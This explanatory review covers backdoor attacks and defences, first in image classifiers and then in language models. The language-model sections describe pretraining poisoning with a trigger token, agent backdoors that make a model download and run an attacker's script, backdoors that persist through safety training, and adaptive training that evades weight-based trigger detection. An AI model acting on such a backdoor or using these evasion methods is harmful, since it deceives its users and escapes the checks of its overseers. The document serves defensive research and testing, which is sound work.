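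A deletion request can also hide a backdoor. The attack in *Injection, Attack and Erasure* had an ASR of 98.4 per cent on CIFAR-10. After the attacker asked for 250 images to be deleted, the ASR fell to 25.1 per cent with one unlearning method and 4.4 per cent with another. Clean accuracy also fell, from 94.3 to 90.1 and 82.9 per cent respectively. An investigator who examined the model only after the deletion might find little evidence of the attack.

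A defender should therefore repeat the tests after every change to the weights, including changes made for legal reasons, and keep a copy of each released version. For large or suspicious deletion requests, it is safest to retrain without the deleted data and test the new model, although this takes more computation than unlearning.

### What researchers usually test

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. Almost 60 per cent of the defences act after training and 33 per cent during it. Fewer than 5 per cent are hybrids, which combine a defence before or during training with one after it, and fewer than 1 per cent cover every phase. This definition of a hybrid excludes some pipelines, such as DeepSweep, which repairs the model and transforms the inputs, both after training.

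About 58 per cent of the defences that Abad and colleagues counted consider an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67 per cent) than at AI conferences (55 per cent). These figures do not support the statement in their introduction that such tests are almost absent. The count does not measure how strong the attacks were, however, and the fact that Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences is a reason to interpret it cautiously.

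Only 9 of the 183 papers measure how well the attacks they use are hidden, and about 5 per cent report running time. More than 73 per cent of the defences are tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20 per cent on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The newest of the five most commonly tested attacks dates from 2021.

The review also includes experiments on about 15 defences, with five attacks, four network architectures and three datasets. The experiments used poisoning rates of 0.5, 1, 5 and 20 per cent, plus zero for comparison. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

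On MNIST, several defences worked well. PDB, which plants a defensive backdoor, kept accuracy at about 99 per cent and the ASR below 10 per cent. On CIFAR-100, Neural Attention Distillation gave the best overall results, with an ASR of about 25 per cent. On ImageNet-1K, only Meta-Sift combined a low ASR (1 per cent or less) with usable accuracy (roughly 66 to 80 per cent). PDB failed to run, I-BAU and Neural Attention Distillation reduced accuracy to almost nothing, and most of the others left the backdoor working.

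Meta-Sift's success did not carry over in the other direction. The table gives average results on CIFAR-100, where Meta-Sift severely reduced accuracy even without an attack.

| Defence | Accuracy with no poisoning (%) | ASR at 0.5% poisoning (%) | ASR at 20% poisoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 71.6 | 34.3 | 20.7 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 68.3 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| I-BAU | 39.6 | 24.6 | 26.2 |
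| Meta-Sift | 12.6 | 8.3 | 68.3 |
| Spectral signatures | 69.1 | 41.4 | 95.3 |
| SCALE-UP | 62.4 | 48.6 | 84.3 |
| BaDExpert | 82.4 | 66.8 | 98.7 |

Spectral signatures probably did so badly at the highest poisoning rate because the poisoned images were no longer outliers. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so relabelling 20 per cent of the dataset puts about 10,000 poisoned images in the target class and makes the clean ones a minority. Few attackers would be so conspicuous, but the result shows why a test needs more than one poisoning rate.

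Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they say probably made some perform worse than they could. BaDExpert, for example, had done far better in its designers' CIFAR-10 tests. But a defender who does not know the attack cannot tune the settings to it. When the reviewers repeated one experiment ten times, accuracy usually stayed about the same, while the ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences. A single run could therefore make a defence look much better or worse than it usually is.

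### A test protocol

These results suggest the following procedure for testing a whole pipeline. Some steps follow the review's recommendations, and others address problems that arise only when stages interact.

1. Write down the threat model before running anything. This includes what the attacker controls and knows, which parts of the defence stay secret, and the highest ASR, false positive rate, accuracy loss and delay that the defender will accept.
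2. Measure the starting point. Record clean accuracy and the ASR without any defence, and check how often the trigger produces the target label in a model that has no backdoor. A trigger built from features of the target class may fool a clean model too, and no repair can be expected to remove that effect.
3. Test each stage alone, then the whole pipeline, then the pipeline with each stage removed in turn. A stage whose removal changes nothing adds no protection against that attack. If the ASR falls when a stage is removed, the stage is interfering with another one.
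4. Attack each stage by breaking the assumption on which it relies, and then attack the whole.
5. Repeat the tests with different triggers, poisoning rates, architectures and datasets. Include simple attacks, because a defence designed for difficult ones can miss them. In the review, one filtering method left BadNets with an ASR of 93.8 per cent.
6. Run everything on clean models. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* reports that one detector, Unicorn, tended to flag every class as the attacker's target even when the model was clean.
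7. Try to bring the backdoor back after repair, by further training with a few poisoned examples and by modifying the trigger. If the owner accepts deletion requests, test the model after some of those as well.
8. Measure the time and memory each stage needs on the same hardware, with and without a backdoor. Some defences in the review ran more slowly on clean models, which are what most defenders will have.

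For the fourth step, published attacks provide a starting point:

| Stage | Assumption | Attack that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering by representation | Poisoned images stand apart from clean ones | Adap-Blend, Adap-Patch |
| STRIP | The trigger still works when another picture covers the image | WaNet, TaCT |
| Autoencoder | The trigger looks unlike anything in clean images | Blended photographs |
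| Pruning | A few neurons carry the backdoor | Grond |
| One-off test before release | The model will not change | UNCLEAN |

Running these one after another is still a static test of the pipeline, because each attack targets only one stage. To test the whole pipeline, one team can design a backdoor using a full description of the pipeline and copies to practise on. A second team then runs the real pipeline with new reference images and random numbers, after which the first team may change only the run-time trigger. This keeps the order of events that makes backdoors different from adversarial examples. If the attack fails, the first team should check that it can beat each stage separately. If it cannot, the attack may have failed because it was weak rather than because the pipeline is strong.

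The work is manageable for a small classifier. Testing six attacks at three poisoning rates, with five training runs for each combination, requires 90 backdoored models. Switching screening, reconstruction and repair on or off gives eight configurations and 720 sets of results, all from the same 90 models. At the eight to ten minutes per CIFAR-10 model that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed, training takes 12 to 15 hours. Filtering adds training time because every filtered dataset needs a new model, and the adaptive attacks will probably take longer than everything else.

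### How many triggered inputs are enough

Suppose a pipeline stops every triggered input in a test. If its true ASR were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent inputs would be $0.99^n$. To claim an ASR below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs this chance to be at most 5 per cent:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

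So the test needs at least 299 triggered inputs, none of them from the target class. If some of the triggers succeed, it needs more:

| Successful triggers | Inputs needed to support an ASR below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |
| 5 | 1,049 |

The DeepSweep experiments measured each rate on 200 images. Even zero successes would support only the claim that the ASR is below about 1.5 per cent. The 1 per cent result for the watermark comes from two successes, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.1 per cent.

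A good pipeline can also fail a test that uses the minimum of 299 inputs. If its true ASR is 0.5 per cent, the chance of no successes is only 22 per cent, so the test would usually fail to support a true claim. With 2,000 inputs, the tester can allow up to 12 successes, and the same pipeline would pass about 79 per cent of the time. The plan for the downloaded classifier set aside 2,000 images for its final test, but with ten equally common classes, about 1,800 would be left after excluding the target class.

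Testing several triggers increases the risk of a false claim. If ten triggers each have a true ASR of 1 per cent, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. To keep the overall risk at 5 per cent, the tester can allow a risk of 0.5 per cent for each trigger, which raises the minimum from 299 to 528 inputs per trigger.

These numbers apply to one trigger on one trained model. Testing ten thousand images on a single model does not show how much the result would vary if the attacker trained the model again. If the pipeline works on 20 independently trained models, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails on fewer than 14 per cent of models trained the same way. An adaptive attacker can also train many models, test them against the pipeline and release the one that gets through most often, rather than one picked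 at random. The tester should therefore let the attacking team do the same and report how many models it tried.

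## Which stages carry over to language models

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting the next one. A backdoor can enter during *pretraining*, when developers train the model on a huge collection of mostly public text, or afterwards during *post-training*, when they use smaller sets of examples to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

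Defences that blend or blur an image have no direct counterpart for text, because a token cannot be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. A language model's output is also open-ended, so a backdoor can do more than make it choose the wrong class from a fixed list, as it would in an image classifier. The model might write gibberish, insert a flaw into a program or run a harmful command on someone's computer.

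Triggers also vary more in language models. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks triggered by one fixed phrase, by several phrases appearing together, or by a topic, style or sentence structure. A topic or style contains no particular word that a defender could delete.

### Filtering when a few hundred documents are enough

Pretraining sets are too large to inspect by hand. One person reading a 1,000-token document every minute without a break would take almost 500 years to read a set of 260 billion tokens.

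*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

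Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, which Anthropic gives as the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack succeeds if the model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by the rise in *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

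A filter that found 60 per cent of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, too few for this attack. But if the attacker published 5,000 documents, a filter that found 95 per cent would still leave 250. False positives matter less when filtering training data than at run time. A filter that wrongly removed 0.1 per cent of 260 million documents would discard 260,000. A developer could do without those documents but could not check them by hand.

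Gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, but Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data when the backdoor switched a model's output from English to German, and when poisoned fine-tuning made a model comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning test, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive post-training, and Anthropic considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

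More complex behaviours probably need more poisoned documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in an *agent*, a language model that runs commands on a user's machine. The trigger, a rare string of characters, made the agent download and run the attacker's script. With 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens, the agent did this at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4 per cent of triggered prompts. With 200 times as many documents, the figure was 20 per cent. The more effective type of poisoned document stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change, so a filter would have little to detect.

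Filters for fine-tuning data can also fail. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to give short answers to general questions. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target, then trained other models on the rest. These models often named the target when asked for their favourite country, religion or leader.

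None of the filters reliably stopped the attack. A language model that knew exactly how the attack worked flagged at most 5.8 per cent of the poisoned examples. After filtering by spectral signatures, GPT-4.1 mini still named the target in 36 to 78 per cent of answers, depending on the target. The test was hard because every example in these datasets was poisoned, so the filters had no clean majority to compare against. But a backdoor version, in which half of the examples were clean and mentions of Ronald Reagan triggered a preference for Catholicism, also survived filtering by the informed language model.

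Here the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. An attack with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues' finding that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, whatever the size of the dataset, therefore does not hold for all poisoning attacks.

### Screening by internal activations

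Using STRIP on text means altering words instead of blending images. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested STRIP on text classifiers and reported an average AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. The paper's own screen leaves the text unchanged and examines how the model processes it, which requires access to the model's layers and a small clean reference set.

The screen combines two scores. For the first, it selects the three layers that best separate the classes on clean text. If $f_i(x)$ is the representation of input $x$ at layer $i$, $c_i$ is the average clean representation and $\Sigma_i$ describes how clean representations normally vary, the distance at that layer is

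$$M_i(x) = \sqrt{(f_i(x) - c_i)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1} (f_i(x) - c_i)}$$

The second score measures how the representation changes between layers. The screen computes the differences $f_{i+1}(x) - f_i(x)$, stacks them as the rows of a matrix and finds its singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, which show how strongly the changes follow each of several directions. The score is

$$\frac{s_1}{\sum_j s_j}$$

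A high score means one direction dominates, which Hu, Ding and colleagues treat as a sign of a trigger. For example, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a score of 0.8, while 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4. The screen puts its two scores on a common scale, takes a weighted sum, and sets the threshold to flag about 5 per cent of clean inputs.

The table gives averages over three datasets, four models with up to 3 billion parameters, and four triggers: a rare word, a fixed sentence, a biblical style and a particular sentence structure.

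| Screen | AUROC | Miss rate (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.53 | 85.3 | 11.9 |
| DAN (distance from clean text, all layers) | 0.84 | 48.4 | 17.6 |
| NAS (neurons outside their normal range) | 0.95 | 32.5 | 5.2 |
| DUP's screen | 0.98 | 6.3 | 5.9 |

The sentence-structure trigger was the hardest to detect. On film reviews, DUP's screen missed between 9.8 and 44.0 per cent of these inputs, depending on the model. All the models sorted text into a few categories, and the attacker had poisoned 20 per cent of the training data, so the results may not hold for a chatbot with a smaller share of poisoned data. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also tracks changes between layers, but in models that generate text. Its method avoids the repeated runs required by an earlier one, LLMScan, which runs the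 model 65 to 113 times for each prompt.

If the model is an agent, a defender can also screen its commands before they run, since the agent must issue a command to cause harm, whatever the trigger looks like. Hu, Hu and colleagues suggest allowing only approved commands, running them in an isolated environment, or asking a person to confirm risky ones. They did not test these measures against their backdoor.

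### Paraphrasing as reconstruction

The closest text equivalent of an autoencoder is a second language model that paraphrases each prompt. Back-translation, which translates the prompt into another language and back, is similar. Both methods are meant to change the words but keep the meaning. They should usually remove a trigger that is a meaningless rare word, and may also remove one that is an unusual sentence structure. If the trigger is a topic, a good paraphrase will keep it because it is part of the meaning, much as an autoencoder tends to keep a pair of glasses.

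Draganov and colleagues provide related evidence from paraphrasing the answers in the training data rather than the prompts at run time. For GPT-4.1 mini, the share of answers that named the target was 32 per cent for Catholicism after paraphrasing, compared with 66 per cent after removing a random tenth of the data. The share was also lower after paraphrasing for Reagan (24 against 78 per cent), but it was higher for the United Kingdom (52 against 36 per cent). Whatever carried the preference could evidently survive a change of wording.

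Paraphrasing every prompt adds a model call and a delay. It can also damage requests that depend on exact wording, such as checking a contract or correcting a program. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a trigger that exploits this problem. The trigger was a file path containing a company's name. A paraphraser would have to leave the path unchanged to avoid breaking the user's request, and that would also preserve the trigger.

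Deleting suspicious words is a simpler alternative. A method called ONION deletes words that make a sentence less predictable, but a trigger made of natural language has no odd word to remove. Hu, Ding and colleagues applied ONION to BERT, an older language model, on film reviews. The ASR was 38.9 per cent for the rare-word trigger, but 93.8 per cent for the fixed sentence, 83.6 per cent for the biblical style and 90.7 per cent for the sentence structure.

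### Persistence through safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into language models and found that they survived later safety training. Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but that none came from pretraining. The result therefore left open whether someone who could only post text on the web could plant a lasting backdoor.

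Hu, Hu and colleagues showed that this is possible, at least in small models. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on a corpus with a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent. Each model then went through clean post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The table gives the ASR of the largest model, where a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

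| After | File-path trigger (%) | Rare-string trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 92.0 | 13.1 |
| Preference training | 91.3 | 13.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7 | 10.5 |

The file-path backdoor was stronger in larger models, with final attack success rates of 13.1, 51.9 and 92.7 per cent from the smallest model to the largest. Paths that never appeared in the poisoned documents also triggered it. Performance on clean tasks did not reveal the backdoor.

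*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend with model size for a different kind of poison, which made models prefer one product or organisation to another without a trigger. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. Clean training may be better at changing a general preference than a response to a trigger that the clean data never contains. It can still weaken some backdoors, as in the language-switching experiment by Souly and colleagues, where further clean pretraining slowly lowered the ASR.

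Finding where a model recognises the trigger is not enough to remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when triggered. It split the models' activations into features, some of which distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the output. Switching off features in the residual stream, the running state that each layer reads and updates, could suppress the unwanted language.

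### Screening first, then repairing

DUP combines two stages. It screens inputs at run time and then uses the flagged ones to repair the model. The repair starts with a copy of the backdoored model, the student, and adds a small set of trainable weights to it while the rest stay fixed. The student learns to disagree with the original model, the teacher, on flagged inputs and to label clean ones correctly:

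$$L = -\lambda_1\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{student} \,\Vert\, \text{teacher}) + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{CE}}$$

The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures disagreement on the flagged inputs, and $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on clean inputs. Each cell in the table lists the screen's miss rate (%) and then the attack success rate (ASR, %) after repair, both on film reviews.

| Trigger | BERT | BART | LLaMA 3B | Qwen 3B |
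|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.0 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 3.8 | 32.1 / 1.4 | 0.4 / 0.2 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.0 / 0.2 | 3.0 / 2.2 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Biblical style | 32.1 / 5.8 | 0.6 / 3.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.0 |
| Sentence structure | 44.0 / 5.5 | 9.8 / 1.2 | 24.1 / 0.7 | 13.1 / 0.0 |

DUP's repair worked even when its screen missed many triggers, presumably because those it caught were enough to train the student. In the image pipeline TTBD, repair mostly failed when it relied on a detector that did no better than chance. DUP's screen always caught more than half of the triggers, so the table does not show whether its repair would also fail with a detector that poor.

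Hu, Ding and colleagues do not report how many triggers get past both stages. Multiplying the two rates gives about 2.4 per cent for the sentence-structure trigger on BERT, but the true figure could be as high as 5.5 per cent if the screen misses every trigger that still works after the repair. The screen may also work less well on the repaired model, where the backdoor is weaker.

Another attack made triggered inputs look more like clean ones inside BERT. After repair, the attack success rate was 12.3 per cent for the biblical-style trigger, up from 5.8, and 8.4 per cent for the sentence-structure trigger, up from 5.5. This attack targeted the distance score but not the changes between layers or the repair, so an adaptive attack that also targeted those might succeed more often.

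### Searching for a trigger made of tokens

For images, trigger inversion adjusts pixel values gradually. Tokens are discrete, so they can't be adjusted this way, and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion possible three-token triggers. The search also has to exclude words that legitimately change a model's answer, such as "magnificent" in a film review, which should make a positive label more likely, without excluding the trigger itself.

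Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, describe a search that handles both problems. For each possible target class $t$, it gives a candidate trigger $z$ the score

$$L_t(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\big[p(y_x \mid x, z) - p(t \mid x, z)\big] + \lambda K_t(z)$$

The sum covers $n$ clean texts from other classes, and $y_x$ is the correct label of text $x$. The first term is low when the candidate makes the model confidently choose $t$. $K_t(z)$ is the average similarity between the model's activations for the candidate and for clean texts from class $t$. It penalises words like "magnificent", which naturally belong with positive reviews. The search has four steps:

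1. Remove tokens that an untuned model already associates strongly with one class.
2. Score every remaining token and keep the 20 with the lowest scores.
3. Add every possible token to each of these, try all the orders, and again keep the best 20.
4. Repeat until the candidates have three tokens.

This method examines at most about 5 million candidates instead of 27 trillion, but it can miss a trigger whose tokens have little effect individually. Li and colleagues fine-tuned ten small models to classify film reviews and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously." in five of them. The token "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in every poisoned model, and the whole phrase ranked first or second in two of them. The best candidates changed more labels, with higher confidence, in the poisoned models than in the clean ones. The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, and they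 leave open-ended output to future work.

Other searches relax that requirement. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it as the next prompt. This set off the backdoor in 23 of 120 combinations of prompt and model, compared with 1 of 120 when the prompt stayed the same. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranks groups of related prompts instead of tokens, so it can suggest which topic triggers the backdoor. It ranked the triggering group well above chance in all eight backdoored models, including one that responded to expressions of obsession with Harry Potter. A defender would presumably need to include prompts close to the trigger's topic.

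*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also activate a backdoor. This makes a backdoor easier to find, because a search may not need to recover the exact trigger phrase. However, deleting one recovered word from prompts may leave others that still activate the backdoor.

### Reading a trigger from fine-tuned weights

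*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) showed that a defender can sometimes identify part of a trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar cites *Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026) as the strongest method that does run the model. That method detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives.

Khilar fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities. The questions often suggested a wrong answer, which the model learned to correct. When the prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored model agreed with the wrong answer instead. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" paired with correct answers, so a method that detected only unusual openings could mistake a decoy for the trigger.

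The defender has the suspect's weights, the base model it came from, and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of that base, one of which serves as the reference. The method assumes that learning a trigger changes the early layers' response to its tokens more than their response to other tokens. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the reference model's weights from the suspect's to get the change $\Delta W$ in each matrix.
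2. Run the trusted base model on each token $k$ after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and record the average input $x_l[k]$ that reaches each layer $l$.
3. Multiply this input by the weight change in each matrix and measure the size of the result.
4. Compare that size with the sizes found between pairs of clean models.
5. Take each token's highest score across the early layers, and report the best token that has at least three letters and no other characters.

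If $\mathcal{M}_l$ is a group of matrices at layer $l$, the third step computes

$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \big\lVert \Delta W_l^M\, x_l[k] \big\rVert$$

and the fourth converts it into

$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation for that token among the clean pairs. Suppose one token has a size of 10, with a clean mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a size of 4, with a clean mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The first scores 1 and the second scores 6, although the first had the larger raw change. This step is essential because any fine-tuning changes the response to some tokens more than others. In one comparison, the method found the trigger in all three models with this step and in none without it.

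Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors (eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium). It was also part of the trigger in 12 of 14 models whose attacker had left the first six layers unchanged to avoid detection, and in 10 of 12 models whose attacker had then retrained those layers on clean data.

A defender can edit the weights so that the early layers ignore the recovered token, or delete the token from prompts. Editing the weights cut the average ASR over six triggers from 100 to 10 per cent. Deleting the token cut the average ASR to 5 per cent and preserved slightly more clean accuracy. In a separate set of 17 models, one pass of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left the ASR at 99 per cent.

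Two adaptive attacks defeat the method. In one, the attacker leaves the first 13 layers unchanged during training, so that the backdoor sits outside the layers the method examines, and then adds misleading weight changes to those 13 layers. The method found the trigger in none of 16 such models. Copying the misleading changes from a clean model destroyed the backdoor in four of eight cases, but using random noise of the same size left the attack success rate at 100 per cent in all eight, so the attacker can evade detection without weakening the backdoor.

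The other attack adds the defender's own measurement to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{l \le 8}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \big\lVert \Delta W_l^M\, x_l[k_{\text{trigger}}] \big\rVert^2$$

The penalty trains the model to use the trigger without changing the early layers' response to it too much. Khilar tried this with two triggers at four penalty strengths. The detection method failed on all eight models, while the attack success rate stayed at 100 per cent and clean accuracy did not change. In every model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one group of matrices, but another token scored higher in a different group. Reporting the best token from each group would have found the trigger in all eight models, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause.

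The method also detects a trace of the backdoor rather than its mechanism. When Khilar restored every examined weight to its original value, the ASR was still 97 per cent. The experiments used one artificial task and models with at most 0.5 billion parameters. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. The comparison assumes a clean base model. If the backdoor entered during pretraining, as in the experiments by Hu, Hu and colleagues, the suspect and reference models would both contain it, and subtracting one from the other would largely cancel it out.
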